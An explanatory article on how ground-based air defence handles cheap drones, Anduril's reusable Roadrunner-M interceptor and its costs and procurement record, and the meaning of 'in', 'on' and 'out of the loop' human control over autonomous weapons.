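# Autonomous air defence, Anduril's Roadrunner-M and the shift to "on the loop" human control

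## How ground-based air defence works, and why cheap drones strain it

Ground-based air defence protects places and troops from air attack. A unit uses radars and other sensors to find approaching aircraft, missiles and drones, and stops the hostile ones with guns, jammers or interceptors, which are missiles or uncrewed aircraft sent to destroy a target. For decades the target was typically a bomber or fighter that cost far more than the missile that brought it down. Armies now also face large numbers of drones that cost much less than the missile, and manufacturers have responded with cheaper interceptors and with software that does more of the crew's work. This software also allows a person to watch and be able to stop an attack ("on the loop") instead of approving each one ("in the loop"). Roadrunner-M, a newer jet-powered interceptor from the American company Anduril, can fly back and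 land if the crew does not use it.

### Detecting and tracking

The U.S. Army's *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS)* (2023), a manual for units that face drones, lists the soldier's tasks as detect, identify, decide and, if necessary, engage. In practice, a crew must also track the object before identifying it and assess afterwards whether the shot worked.

Radar does most of the detecting. It transmits radio energy and measures what objects reflect back. A large aircraft at height shows up at long range, but a small drone near the ground reflects little energy and can disappear behind a hill or a row of buildings. The US Congressional Budget Office's *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (July 2026) conservatively puts radar's range against small drones at about 6 miles. Radio-frequency sensors, which pick up the link between a drone and its pilot, reach about 2.5 miles.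 They detect nothing if the drone follows a pre-programmed route or its pilot steers it through a fibre-optic cable, and both methods are now in use in Ukraine. Microphones are cheap, but background noise easily interferes with them.

Small drones are also hard to pick out on radar, because they fly slowly, hover and change direction, and can resemble birds or swaying trees. Engineers can set the radar's software to discard slow, faint returns, but it may then discard drones too. If the software keeps every return, the operator has to look for drones on a screen crowded with birds.

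A single radar return is only a point. Tracking software joins successive returns into a path and estimates the object's height, speed and heading, so that a weapon can aim at where the object will be. This is fairly easy with a rocket or mortar shell, which follows a regular curve, but harder with a drone that stops in mid-air, because the software may drop the track or start a second one for the same object. An operator can correct such errors by hand if there are only a few tracks to watch.

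### Identifying

Next the crew has to work out what the object is and whose it is. Every later step depends on this, because a well-drilled crew with an accurate missile will destroy an airliner if it has been misidentified as hostile.

Air defence crews recognise friendly military aircraft through a procedure called identification friend or foe (IFF). An interrogator, usually beside the radar, transmits a coded question, and a transponder, a radio on the aircraft, automatically returns an encrypted answer. Both devices need the right cryptographic key for that period. If the answer is correct, the crew's screen marks the aircraft as friendly. Airliners also carry transponders, which send the aircraft's height and a code assigned by air traffic control, without encryption.

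A correct encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. The transponder may have failed, ground staff may have loaded yesterday's key, the pilot may have switched the transponder off to avoid giving away the aircraft's position, or the interrogator may be faulty. Attack drones and missiles generally do not reply either, so this test cannot distinguish them from a friendly jet with a dead transponder. Civil codes can be faked because anyone with the equipment can transmit one.

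Crews therefore also look at speed, height and route. Commanders reserve corridors and altitudes for friendly aircraft at stated times, and an object that keeps to the plan is probably friendly. This method fails if the plan has not reached the battery, or if a pilot leaves the corridor because of weather, damage or an emergency. A misaligned radar will also show an innocent aircraft on the wrong heading. Speed and height do not always distinguish one type of aircraft from another, because a light aeroplane and a propeller-driven attack drone can fly at much the same speed and altitude. An enemy who has worked out where the corridors are can also send drones along them.

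Visual confirmation is the most intuitive check, but it comes latest. According to the Congressional Budget Office, ordinary cameras can detect small drones up to about 2 miles away in good light, and cameras that sense heat can detect them up to about 1.3 miles away. Fog, rain, smoke and trees reduce these ranges. Even a clear picture may not show whose drone it is, because both sides in a war may fly the same commercial model. It may also reveal little about the drone's purpose, since a drone over a base could be carrying explosives or only a camera.

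In modern systems, software combines these clues and displays the result as a symbol, so the operator may never look at the object itself. When several batteries share tracks over a network, one wrong symbol can reach all of them.

A crew that mistakes a friend for an enemy may attack its own or allied forces, known as friendly fire, or kill civilians. If it mistakes an enemy for a friend, or waits too long for better evidence, it lets through a "leaker", a hostile target that gets past the defence. Given the same evidence, a stricter standard for firing reduces mistaken attacks but lets more leakers through.

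### Deciding, engaging and assessing

Whether a crew may fire depends on its orders as well as on what it knows. Rules of engagement are the instructions in which commanders set out when their forces may use force, against what, and on whose authority. Air-defence units also work under a weapons-control order, which a commander can change as the situation changes. US forces use three:

- Under "weapons hold", crews fire only in self-defence or on a direct order.
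- Under "weapons tight", they fire only at targets that they have identified as hostile.
- Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything that they have not identified as friendly.

When an aircraft's transponder is silent, crews operating under "tight" must hold fire unless other evidence indicates that it is hostile. Under "free", they may attack it unless it has been identified as friendly.

Target selection is the decision to attack a particular object or group of objects. An officer in the battery's control post or someone at a higher headquarters may make this decision. Some systems, including Patriot, also have an automatic mode in which the computer can fire without separate approval for each shot. A fire-control computer works out which launcher can reach the target, and where and when the interceptor would meet it. The crew must also consider stray projectiles and falling debris,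 which can injure the people under the defence and may rule out some weapons near a town.

Strictly, an engagement is an attack on a particular target, from the commitment of a weapon to its effect. When a launcher fires a guided missile, the radar keeps following the target while guidance from the ground or from a sensor on board steers the missile to the meeting point, where it strikes the target or explodes close by. A jammer interferes with a drone's radio link until the drone hovers, flies home or goes to another preset place. This takes time, and a jammer that works on one drone's channel has to stay with that drone until the jamming takes effect. Some uncrewed interceptors can circle over the defended area or turn to another threat after launch, as the Congressional Budget Office notes.

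The last step is assessment, in which the radar operator checks whether the track has stopped or begun to fall. A camera may also show wreckage. A damaged target can keep flying for a while, and debris can look like a live target. If there is time, the crew can fire once, check the result and fire again only if necessary. Otherwise, it may have to launch two or more interceptors at the outset and accept that some will be wasted.

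Each of the six steps takes time, during which the target gets closer, so sensors must have a longer range than weapons.

### What kinds of target these are

The US Department of Defense sorts drones into five groups. The Army manual describes the groups by weight, operating height and speed, as in the table, while the Congressional Budget Office says they are based on propulsion and payload.

| Group | Weight (lb) | Usual height (ft) | Speed (knots) | Example from the Army manual |
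|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–20 | below 1,200 | under 100 | DJI Mavic, a commercial quadcopter |
| 2 | 21–55 | below 3,500 | 101–250 | SKY-09P |
| 3 | 56–1,320 | below 18,000 | 101–250 | Shahed, an Iranian attack drone |
| 4 | over 1,320 | below 18,000 | any | Forpost |
| 5 | over 1,320 | above 18,000 | any | Wing Loong II |

Sources define "small" drones differently. The budget office includes the first three groups, while the Army manual includes only the first two. The Shahed belongs to Group 3. The manual describes existing air and missile defences as effective against this group, but elsewhere warns that modern sensors have difficulty detecting Group 3 drones far enough away.

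The Shahed is a one-way attack drone, which flies into its target and explodes. The usual version has a propeller and flies at roughly the speed of a light aircraft towards coordinates that its operators set before launch. Many weapons are fast enough to catch it, but defenders struggle to find it early and to have enough weapons when dozens arrive together.

A cruise missile also flies low on wings, but a typical one has a jet engine, flies several times faster and carries a larger warhead. The defending crew has much less time to react, and fewer kinds of weapon can reach it. A crewed aircraft may be faster still, and can attack from a distance without flying over its target. Unlike a drone on a preset route, it can answer a radio call or turn away after a warning, and shooting one down by mistake can kill the people on board. A ballistic missile is carried by a rocket high into the atmosphere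 or above it. It comes down at several times the speed of sound, and only a few types of interceptor can stop it.

### The price of a shot

A Shahed costs between $20,000 and $50,000 to produce, according to a Reuters estimate that Fortune (2026) cited in April. The PAC-3 MSE, the most advanced Patriot interceptor, costs $3.9 million, according to Small Wars Journal. The National's *Why the US needs to rebuild its missile interceptor arsenal* (2026) puts the Army's fiscal 2027 budget request at $12.2 billion for 2,798 missiles, which works out at about $4.4 million each. At roughly $4 million, one missile costs as much as 80 to 200 drones.

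The comparison leaves out the value of what the drone would have hit. CBS News' *Iran War could cost $2 billion per month, Congressional Budget Office estimates* notes that a radar for THAAD, the US system against ballistic missiles at high altitude, can cost roughly $500 million, and that Iran destroyed one in this year's war. Firing a Patriot to save such a radar is worth the cost. The defender has a problem when the attacker can keep sending drones for longer than the defender can keep replacing its missiles.

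The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 showed how quickly interceptor stocks can fall. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran* (2026) reports a Congressional Budget Office estimate that US forces had probably used between half and two-thirds of the country's stock of some interceptor types by September. The estimate covers Patriot, THAAD and the Navy's SM-3 and SM-6 together. Military Times' *Iran war has cost $38 billion, depleted two-thirds of US missile interceptors* (2026) explains that the count starts in June 2025, so it includes interceptors that US forces fired to defend Israel before the present war. The Pentagon does not publish its stocks and did not answer the budget office's questions, so the analysts compared reported use with the number of missiles the Pentagon had ever bought, and they warned of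 considerable uncertainty. They expect replacement to take at least five years even if production rises.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimates Patriot stocks from budget documents and other public sources. It put them at 2,330 interceptors before the war and 1,030 at the April ceasefire, according to Associated Press' *Recent fighting with Iran further draws down key US air defense stockpiles* (2026), and at fewer than 850 by the end of July, according to The National. Three people with knowledge of the stockpile told CNN that these estimates were close to the government's internal figures. The White House denies any shortage. But the Pentagon's inspector general has reported "strategic inventory shortfalls", and in July the Army awarded Lockheed Martin a contract worth up to $58.6 billion for PAC-3 MSE missiles through fiscal 2032,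 according to Army Times (2026).

Cheap drones are only part of the cause. Defense One (2026) reports an estimate by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, that US and allied forces used about 1,738 surface-to-air munitions against 565 ballistic and 57 cruise missiles in the first four days. That is nearly three per missile, not counting any drones. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, told Congress in May that the United States and its partners had intercepted over 6,000 one-way attack drones and more than 1,500 ballistic missiles. The Congressional Research Service cites US officials as saying that US forces had fired about 2,050 Patriot, THAAD and Standard missiles by August. Even if each had hit a separate target, they would account for little more than a quarter of those interceptions, so partners' missiles and other weapons must have dealt with the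 rest.

The drones still add to the strain, because each Patriot interceptor fired at a Shahed leaves one fewer for ballistic missiles. CSIS sees no good alternative to Patriot and THAAD for stopping those missiles. It also expects that crews may fire fewer interceptors at each target as stocks shrink, which raises the chance that a target gets through, though perhaps only slightly.

This is why there is interest in cheaper interceptors. An interceptor whose price is closer to a drone's could handle the slower targets, leaving Patriots for the missiles that few other weapons can stop. The Congressional Research Service lists low-cost alternatives to existing interceptors among the subjects Congress may want to examine.

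More interceptors alone do not help the crew identify targets faster. In a saturation attack, more targets arrive at once than the defence can handle one by one. The budget office concluded that a large enough attack could overwhelm even the most complete defence it studied, which would cost $74 million for one base. One remedy is to add crews. The office estimates that round-the-clock cover would take a company of 66 soldiers per site, at $6.6 million a year, so a hundred sites would need 6,600 soldiers. Software can follow and compare many tracks at once without a proportional increase in staff, which makes it attractive to automate identification, the assignment of weapons to targets and, in some systems, firing.

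## Roadrunner-M: design, cost and record

Anduril built Roadrunner-M to stop drones and cruise missiles for far less than a Patriot interceptor costs. Because the aircraft can land, a crew can send it to inspect a doubtful radar track and call it back if the object is harmless.

### The aircraft and its launch box

*Anduril Roadrunner* (Parsch, 2025) gives the aircraft's length as about 1.5 metres. Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, says one person can move it. Two small Anduril-designed turbojets power it, and much of the airframe is carbon fibre. The "M" stands for munition, because this version carries a high-explosive warhead. Anduril also offers the airframe with other payloads, and entered one version in a wildfire-fighting competition.

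Roadrunner's turbojet can run at low power while the aircraft circles, then slow it for a landing. Most small air-defence missiles use a solid-fuel rocket motor, which accelerates hard and gives a higher top speed, but soon burns out and cannot be shut down and restarted. Roadrunner also steers by turning its exhaust (thrust vectoring), which works even when the aircraft is moving too slowly for fins to have much effect.

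Anduril describes Roadrunner-M's speed only as "high subsonic", which usually means at least 80 per cent of the speed of sound, or about 1,000 km/h near the ground. That is several times as fast as a propeller-driven Shahed and about as fast as many cruise missiles.

The interceptor is stored in a closed box that Anduril calls a "nest". TWZ's *Roadrunner Reusable Anti-Air Interceptor Breaks Cover* reports that the box controls the conditions inside and continuously monitors the interceptor's systems. Anduril says the box can go months without a visit from a technician. A commander could therefore spread boxes around a base, or put them on trucks and ships, and launch the interceptors remotely. Automatic checks can find a flat battery or a dead sensor, but they cannot fully confirm that an engine will start after months in a desert. Anduril has published no failure rate for stored interceptors.

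### From radar track to landing

A sortie begins when a radar or camera tower on the ground detects an object. Command software shows the object to an operator, who orders the launch. The box opens and the interceptor rises vertically before turning towards the object.

Ground sensors only have to direct Roadrunner-M to roughly the right area. It then switches to its own seeker, as does its main American rival, Raytheon's Coyote, according to TWZ's *Coyote, Roadrunner Loitering Drone Interceptors To Arm U.S. Navy Destroyers*. Luckey says the onboard computer finds the target and calculates a path to it. The interceptor also sends its sensor data to the ground, Sandboxx reports, so the crew can take a second look at an object they may have seen only as a symbol on a screen.

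If the crew orders an attack, the interceptor closes in and detonates its warhead, destroying itself as well. If the crew recalls it, it flies to a preset landing point, turns upright, unfolds four legs and lands using its engines, much like a SpaceX booster. Luckey says it can refuel and take off again within a couple of minutes.

Chris Brose, Anduril's chief strategy officer, says crews can "launch without regret". Launching early also gives them more time to decide. But an interceptor chasing a flock of birds is not available for the next drone, and an enemy could use decoys to prompt launches before the real attack. Each recall brings a jet with an explosive warhead back to a place where people may be working.

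### What Anduril has demonstrated and what it claims

The best public evidence that the sequence works is a demonstration in Nevada in November 2023. A person marked the target drone as hostile and ordered the attack, and Bloomberg reporters watched Roadrunner-M take off, approach the drone and land again. It did not destroy the drone because Anduril had replaced the explosion with a proximity sensor that registered the pass. The company has also released a video of an interception, made for the product launch, but it does not show how many attempts failed.

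In its press release, which appears in ASDNews' *Anduril Unveils Roadrunner & Roadrunner-M*, Anduril claims ten times the one-way range and three times the warhead payload of "similar offerings on the market", as well as three times the manoeuvrability. It does not name the rivals, so outsiders cannot convert these ratios into figures. Ten times the range would be 50 km if the rival reaches 5 km, but 150 km if it reaches 15 km. Anduril adds that one operator can supervise several "squadrons" of Roadrunners, but does not say how many aircraft make up a squadron.

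Roadrunner-M's exact speed, maximum altitude, range, flight time and seeker type are undisclosed. The chance that an attack destroys its target, which matters most for the cost of using the weapon, is also undisclosed.

### What Lattice does

Roadrunner-M works without Anduril's other products. Luckey says buyers can connect it to whatever radar or command system they already have. Anduril's own command system is Lattice, software that combines sensor data, shows targets to an operator and assigns weapons to those targets.

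Combining sensor data is difficult. If a radar, a camera and a radio-frequency sensor each report an object north of a base, the software has to work out whether there are three drones or one. If the positions and movements match, it can merge the reports into a single track and keep following the drone when the camera loses it in cloud. A wrong match could hide a second drone or give one aircraft another's identity.

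The operator then sees the track on a screen and can direct a weapon from the same screen. Marine Corps Systems Command's *PM GBAD successfully demonstrates kinetic interceptor capability* (2026) describes a test of this arrangement at Yuma, Arizona, on 10 March 2026. Once a track is labelled "hostile", the operator uses Lattice to send Anvil, a small electric quadcopter from Anduril that rams other drones. The system destroyed several drones from Groups 1 and 2, the two lightest classes. These results are not evidence about Roadrunner-M, which has different engines and destroys its target in a different way.

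The Army has chosen Lattice too. *Army, DIU Select Anduril to Advance Next-Generation Counter-UAS Fire Control Capabilities* (Ames, 2025) announced in October that Anduril had won a competition for counter-drone fire control. Press reports in November identified the software as Lattice and the programme as IBCS-M, part of the Army's effort to link its air-defence sensors and weapons. The AI-generated summaries in OECD's *US Army Selects Anduril's AI Lattice Platform for Autonomous Counter-Drone Operations* describe successful live-fire interceptions at Yuma, which one outlet's headline called a "perfect killstreak". A perfect result means little without the number of targets and the test conditions. It is also weak evidence of how Lattice would cope with dozens of drones, heavy jamming and friendly aircraft at once.

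In March 2026 the U.S. Army (2026) announced a contract with Anduril worth up to $20 billion over ten years, the last five of which are optional. The Army has not committed to spending that amount. The contract covers Anduril's commercially available products in general and replaces more than 120 separate purchasing arrangements, so the $20 billion is not for Lattice or Roadrunner-M alone. The contract does make Lattice easier to buy. Brigadier General Matt Ross, who directs the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, called it a "critical step" towards getting counter-drone systems to work together. If many sites adopt the same software, a fault in it could affect all of them.

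### Orders and deployments

US Special Operations Command backed Roadrunner early. It awarded Anduril $12.5 million for the project in 2022, according to C4ISRNET, and already had a ten-year contract with the company for counter-drone equipment, worth up to $1 billion. For fiscal 2024 the command requested another $19 million to speed up development. Budget documents cited by Breaking Defense (2023) show that the command wanted the interceptor to counter Group 3 drones, the class that includes the Shahed. Anduril says it pays for its own research and development, but Roadrunner evidently received some public money too.

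Anduril unveiled the aircraft in December 2023, about two years after the first sketch. Its executives told Defense One (2023) that the price was in the "low six figures" and that they expected it to fall as orders grew. The company already had an American customer for hundreds of interceptors, but the executives would not name it. According to Anduril, combat evaluation, in which forces try out a weapon on deployment, began in January 2024.

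A larger order followed in October 2024. Trimble reported in *Anduril To Produce Roadrunner-M Interceptors For Defense Department* that the Pentagon would pay nearly $250 million for more than 500 interceptors. Because that sum also covered Pulsar, Anduril's portable jammer, each Roadrunner-M cost at most about $500,000. This is consistent with the price Anduril had quoted but does not confirm it. Anduril planned to complete deliveries by the end of 2025 and said that several services would use the equipment.

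It is less clear whether the Navy has used Roadrunner-M. In March 2025 Admiral Daryl Caudle said that destroyers escorting the carrier USS Gerald R. Ford would carry both Roadrunner-M and Coyote. They were meant to stop Houthi drones far more cheaply than the Navy's usual missiles, according to Stars and Stripes (2025). Photographs from that summer show Coyote launchers on two of the destroyers. TWZ's *Coyote Loitering Drone Interceptors Have Arrived On U.S. Navy Destroyers* (2025) found nothing in the photographs that resembled Roadrunner's launch box.

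*U.S. Navy Installs More Counter-UAS Systems On Destroyers* (Everstine, 2026) nevertheless reported that the Navy had installed both weapons on four destroyers. Naval News' *Mystery U.S. Navy Launcher Identified as Upgraded Coyote Missile Launcher* (2026) reported only that the Navy had tested Roadrunner, Coyote and a gun-fired projectile before the Ford deployed, and had put at least two of the three on four ships. These accounts could all be right if the boxes were out of view or arrived later.

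Coyote's place in the fleet is much clearer. TWZ's *Navy Rushing To Arm Carrier Strike Groups With Hellfire Missiles* reports that the Navy has since fitted destroyers with a launcher that holds eight Coyotes instead of four, and that its newer budget documents include money for Coyote launchers.

The largest potential export is to Kuwait. On 3 June 2026 an Iranian attack on the country's international airport killed one person and injured more than 60 (Stassis, 2026). Two days later the US State Department approved a $1.98 billion package of Anduril equipment. *US approves Anduril C-UAS sale to Kuwait* (Binnie, 2026) lists Roadrunner-M and Anvil interceptors, Pulsar jammers, surveillance towers, Lattice and an operations centre. The package also includes training and logistics.

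US approval does not complete the sale. Breaking Defense's *US approves $2B sale of Anduril counter-drone systems to Kuwait* (2026) notes that Congress had 30 days to block the deal, which it rarely does, and that quantities and prices often change in negotiation. The State Department gave no quantities, so there is no way to calculate what Kuwait would pay for each Roadrunner-M. Zafer Al Ajami, a retired Kuwaiti air force colonel, told the same outlet that Shaheds had overwhelmed Patriot batteries at the airport and that the new equipment would fill this gap, which explains Kuwait's interest but is not evidence that the equipment works.

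### No public record of a kill

Roadrunner-M has no publicly confirmed shootdown of an enemy aircraft, drone or missile, and no independent test results are public. In 2025, Rivista Italiana Difesa described Coyote as combat-proven and Roadrunner-M as still under operational evaluation.

The war with Iran would have been an obvious occasion to use Roadrunner-M. In a March 2026 Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2026), however, one US official said there were few effective anti-drone defences in the Middle East, and another called the American response to the Shaheds "disappointing". By then Anduril should have delivered all 500 interceptors from the 2024 order, but where the Pentagon sent them is not public.

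Tom Karako, who directs the Missile Defense Project at CSIS, suspected in April that Coyote and Merops had destroyed most of the drones shot down. Merops is a cheap interceptor system that US forces adopted after its use in Ukraine. DefenseScoop reported his view in *U.S. military to continue dispatching counter-drone capabilities to the Middle East* (2026). It also asked US Central Command how many drones its forces had shot down, but got no figure. How much Merops contributed is unclear. An American official told Business Insider that US forces had destroyed a Shahed with it for the first time in Kuwait, according to Babel's *Медіа*, a Ukrainian news report.

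None of this proves that Roadrunner-M has failed, or even that it has no kills, because special operations forces often keep details of their equipment secret. But Anduril is looking for foreign buyers, so it would have good reason to publicise a success if its customer allowed it.

The test failures that the press has reported at Anduril concern other products:

- Altius drones crashed twice in US Air Force tests in November 2025, and one of them nosedived 8,000 feet, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*.
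- More than a dozen drone boats running Lattice shut down in May 2025 because they had not followed their instructions, as The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* recounts from the Wall Street Journal.
- A test of Anvil caused a 22-acre fire in Oregon that August, according to dev.ua's *Miltech startup Anduril's autonomous weapon fails in combat testing*.

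The boat incident is the most relevant here because Roadrunner-M can run on the same software, Lattice. But steering boats is a different task from tracking drones, so the incident shows only that Lattice has had trouble in a Navy exercise. Anduril responded to the reports in a blog post, saying that it does fail "a lot".

### What a kill costs, and when reuse helps

Anduril says that a crew can recover and reuse Roadrunner-M "at near-zero cost". This sounds like a large saving, but it applies only to interceptors that come back. A simple formula shows how much difference it makes:

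Cost per kill = C/p + k × r

Here C is the price of an interceptor and p is the chance that one attack destroys its target. Each kill takes 1/p attacks on average, and each attack uses up an interceptor, so the interceptors cost C/p per kill. The number of recalled sorties per kill is k, and r is the cost of recovering one.

If the same interceptor could not land, the crew would also lose it on recalled sorties, and a kill would cost C/p + k × C. Reuse therefore saves k × (C − r) per kill. If every launch ends in an attack, k is zero and reuse saves nothing.

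The table calculates this using prices of $250,000 for Roadrunner-M and $100,000 for Coyote Block 2, the standard version. It assumes that 80 per cent of each interceptor's attacks succeed and that recovering a Roadrunner costs $5,000. The success rate and recovery cost are illustrative, since no measured values are public.

| Recalled sorties per kill | Roadrunner-M | Same aircraft, if it could not land | Coyote Block 2 |
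|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $312,500 | $312,500 | $125,000 |
| 2 | $322,500 | $812,500 | $325,000 |
| 4 | $332,500 | $1,312,500 | $525,000 |

On these figures, Roadrunner-M becomes cheaper than Coyote at about two recalled sorties per kill. If Roadrunner-M instead costs $500,000, that rises to more than five. The comparison also assumes that a Coyote crew launches just as freely, although a crew that cannot recover its interceptors will probably wait for better evidence. If that crew never launches needlessly, the first row applies, and Coyote costs less than half as much as Roadrunner-M. Waiting also raises the risk that a target gets through, which the formula leaves out.

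Recovery may also cost more than fuel and labour. If one landing in 50 wrecks a $250,000 aircraft, that adds $5,000 to the average cost of a recovery, and engine wear adds more. Attacks would cost less than C/p if a Roadrunner-M that missed could still fly home, but Anduril has not said whether it can.

Reuse also helps preserve the stock of interceptors, because a recalled one can be kept. On a ship at sea or at a remote base, avoiding running out may matter more than saving money. Still, at $312,500 per kill, the defender spends as much as it costs to build 6 to 16 Shaheds. Anduril says that Roadrunner-M can destroy threats "up to 100 times more expensive" than itself. At $250,000 per interceptor, that would mean a $25 million target, which is the price of a large military aircraft and far more than that of an attack drone.

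### Coyote, Stinger and the Ukrainian interceptors

Armies already have several other weapons for the same job, including Stinger, a small missile that soldiers can fire from the shoulder, and Sting, an interceptor drone from the Ukrainian group Wild Hornets.

| Interceptor | Approximate price | Reach | Speed | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadrunner-M | low hundreds of thousands of dollars | undisclosed | high subsonic | sensors on the ground, then its own seeker |
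| Coyote Block 2 | $100,000 | short; a new version is to fly farther | subsonic; a new version is to be faster | sensors on the ground, then its own seeker |
| Stinger | $400,000 | up to about 8 km | about twice the speed of sound | homes in on the target's heat |
| Sting | $2,100 | up to 25 km | up to 343 km/h | a pilot steers it with a thermal camera |

Stinger is the fastest of the four, but it cannot circle while the crew decides, and it cannot be recovered after firing. It is also the only one that probably costs more than Roadrunner-M.

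Coyote, the closest rival to Roadrunner-M, has a jet engine, can loiter and has a combat record. Naval News reports that in the Iran war it sometimes served as the last line of defence for critical infrastructure. Roadrunner is also no longer the only interceptor that can land. In a US Army demonstration in 2026, Raytheon launched and recovered the Block 3NK, a Coyote that stops drones without an explosive warhead, according to Business Standard's *Power arcade* (2026).

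Raytheon is also developing a Coyote with a rocket in place of the jet. Trevithick (2026), in *New Coyote Anti-Drone Interceptor Swaps Jet Engine For Rocket Power*, explains that more capable attack drones have created a need for interceptors that fly faster and farther. Anduril announced a family of rocket-powered interceptors, Steelfin, in the same month. Military Times' *Anduril reveals family of surface-to-air interceptor missiles* (2026) puts the first flight tests in 2027. Like the new Coyote, Steelfin adds speed that a small jet cannot provide. It is also meant to cover a wider range of threats, including ballistic missiles, so it is not simply a replacement for Roadrunner-M.

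Ukraine has opted for cheap interceptors in large numbers. Wild Hornets, which makes the Sting, claims that it brought down more than 15,500 Russian drones between October 2025 and September 2026, including over 10,000 Shaheds or Gerans, the Russian version. Some of the manufacturer's figures may be wrong or double-counted, but even half that total would give Sting a far stronger public record than Roadrunner-M.

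The success rate is unknown because the number of launches is unknown, but production figures allow a rough estimate. Wild Hornets was making over 10,000 Stings a month by March 2026, while claimed kills average about 1,300 a month. If crews had launched 10,000 every month, they would have used about eight Stings per kill, at a cost of roughly $17,000, which is still less than the lowest estimate for a Shahed. The real cost per kill is probably lower, since some Stings must be in storage or used for training. These figures exclude pilots, radars and ground stations. Ukraine also has many experienced pilots, and a buyer would not get them with the drones.

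Being reusable gives the Roadrunner-M little advantage over a Sting that costs $2,100. If recovering, checking and refuelling a Roadrunner-M costs more than that, it is cheaper to use up a Sting.

The United States has bought low-cost interceptors in large numbers. A Merops interceptor costs about $15,000 and flies at more than 280 km/h, and Ukrainian forces had destroyed over 1,000 Shaheds with it by November 2025, according to Babel. Janes reports that the US Army bought 13,000 Merops interceptors within about eight days of the start of the Iran war. That is about 26 times the size of the Roadrunner-M order of October 2024.

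Roadrunner-M is therefore hard to justify on cost against propeller-driven Shaheds. It is easier to justify against jet-powered drones and cruise missiles, many of which can outrun cheaper interceptors such as the Sting and the Merops. But cheaper interceptors have begun to shoot down some of these faster targets too. A Sting brought down a jet-powered Geran-3 for the first time in December 2025, and in September 2026 a newer version, Sting S, destroyed a Geran-5, which Ukrainian reports class as a small cruise missile.

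## In, on and out of the loop: what the words mean

When Anduril demonstrated Roadrunner-M in November 2023, a person ordered the interceptor to attack. Military writers call this having a human "in the loop". Anduril also says that one operator can supervise several squadrons at once, which sounds closer to being "on the loop". If the operator does nothing, an in-the-loop weapon doesn't attack, because it needs a person's consent, whereas an on-the-loop weapon goes ahead, because the person has only a veto. When humans are "out of the loop", nobody can intervene in time.

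### Where the terms come from

The loop was originally a feedback loop. A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off and measures again. Some loops run by themselves, while others include a person, such as a driver who watches the road and corrects the steering. *The End of the Loop* (2026), an article by the US Army lawyer Jason DiNapoli, traces the distinction to a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA. In that review, M. J. Pedelty divided control systems into those with and those without a human in the loop.

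Computers made another arrangement possible, in which the machine ran the loop from moment to moment while a person set its goals, watched it and stepped in when necessary. Engineers who worked on remotely operated machines, notably Thomas Sheridan at MIT, called this supervisory control. In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale of automation that includes both consent and veto. At level five the computer acts if the person approves, and at level six it tells the person what it is about to do in time for the person to stop it.

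Armed forces later applied this language to weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) quotes a US Air Force forecast that people would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring how machines carried out certain decisions. The same report, a joint work with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, gave definitions that DiNapoli and others still cite:

- **In the loop:** the weapon can select targets and deliver force only with a human command.
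- **On the loop:** the weapon can select targets and deliver force under the oversight of an operator who can override it.
- **Out of the loop:** the weapon can select targets and deliver force without any human input or interaction.

Human Rights Watch wanted a ban on "fully autonomous weapons", including any on-the-loop weapon with supervision so limited that it is effectively out of the loop. A stop button alone therefore doesn't exempt a weapon, although the definition sets no minimum for the time or attention that the person supervising it must have.

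Officials have used the terms loosely. A 2021 Pentagon press release on small drones, which DiNapoli quotes, said that the rules of engagement still required a human in the loop. Colonel Marc Pelini, of the Pentagon's counter-drone office, told reporters that it had no authority to have a human *out of* the loop. Pelini's wording would permit a system in which the operator has only a veto, but the press release's wording would not.

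Some officials have argued for the change. General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who then commanded North American air defence, told senators in 2020 that the military had to move from "in the loop" to "on the loop" to decide fast enough. In 2024 Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said he no longer thought it possible to keep a human in the loop for every autonomous decision.

### The Pentagon's definitions

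Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapon systems, does not use the loop terms. It classifies weapons mainly by who selects the target. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the original Directive of 2012, gives these definitions:

- A **semi-autonomous weapon system**, once activated, is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.
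- An **autonomous weapon system**, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
- An **operator-supervised autonomous weapon system** is an autonomous weapon whose design lets operators intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

A semi-autonomous weapon's software may find, track and identify objects, suggest targets to the operator, prioritise the selected ones, choose when to fire and steer the weapon to its target. The operator must still decide which targets to attack.

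The 2012 text used the term "human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists recorded at the time, while the 2023 text uses only "operator". The change matters little, because the glossary defines an operator as a person. A larger revision may be coming. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the Directive within 90 days, or by early September. These are also one country's categories, and governments have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons for international use, according to a Congressional Research Service primer (2026).

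Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) compares the two sets of terms. They roughly match, as the table shows.

| Loop term | What an attack requires | Nearest term in the Directive | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop (consent) | a person approves it | semi-autonomous | one selection can cover a whole group of targets |
| On the loop (veto) | nobody stops it | operator-supervised autonomous | the Directive counts this as a kind of autonomous weapon |
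| Out of the loop | nothing more from a person | autonomous | the Directive has no separate name for unsupervised weapons |

The word "autonomous" causes the most confusion. A general who calls a supervised air-defence gun autonomous and a campaigner who says it is not *fully* autonomous can agree on how the gun works. The general is using the Directive's definition, while the campaigner may be using Human Rights Watch's.

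The vocabularies also differ over what happens after firing. A soldier who fires a Stinger chooses the target but cannot call the missile back. The Directive classes such "fire and forget" weapons as semi-autonomous because a person selected the target. In loop terms, the soldier consented to the attack but could not veto it after launch. An operator may therefore have the power to consent, the power to veto, both or neither.

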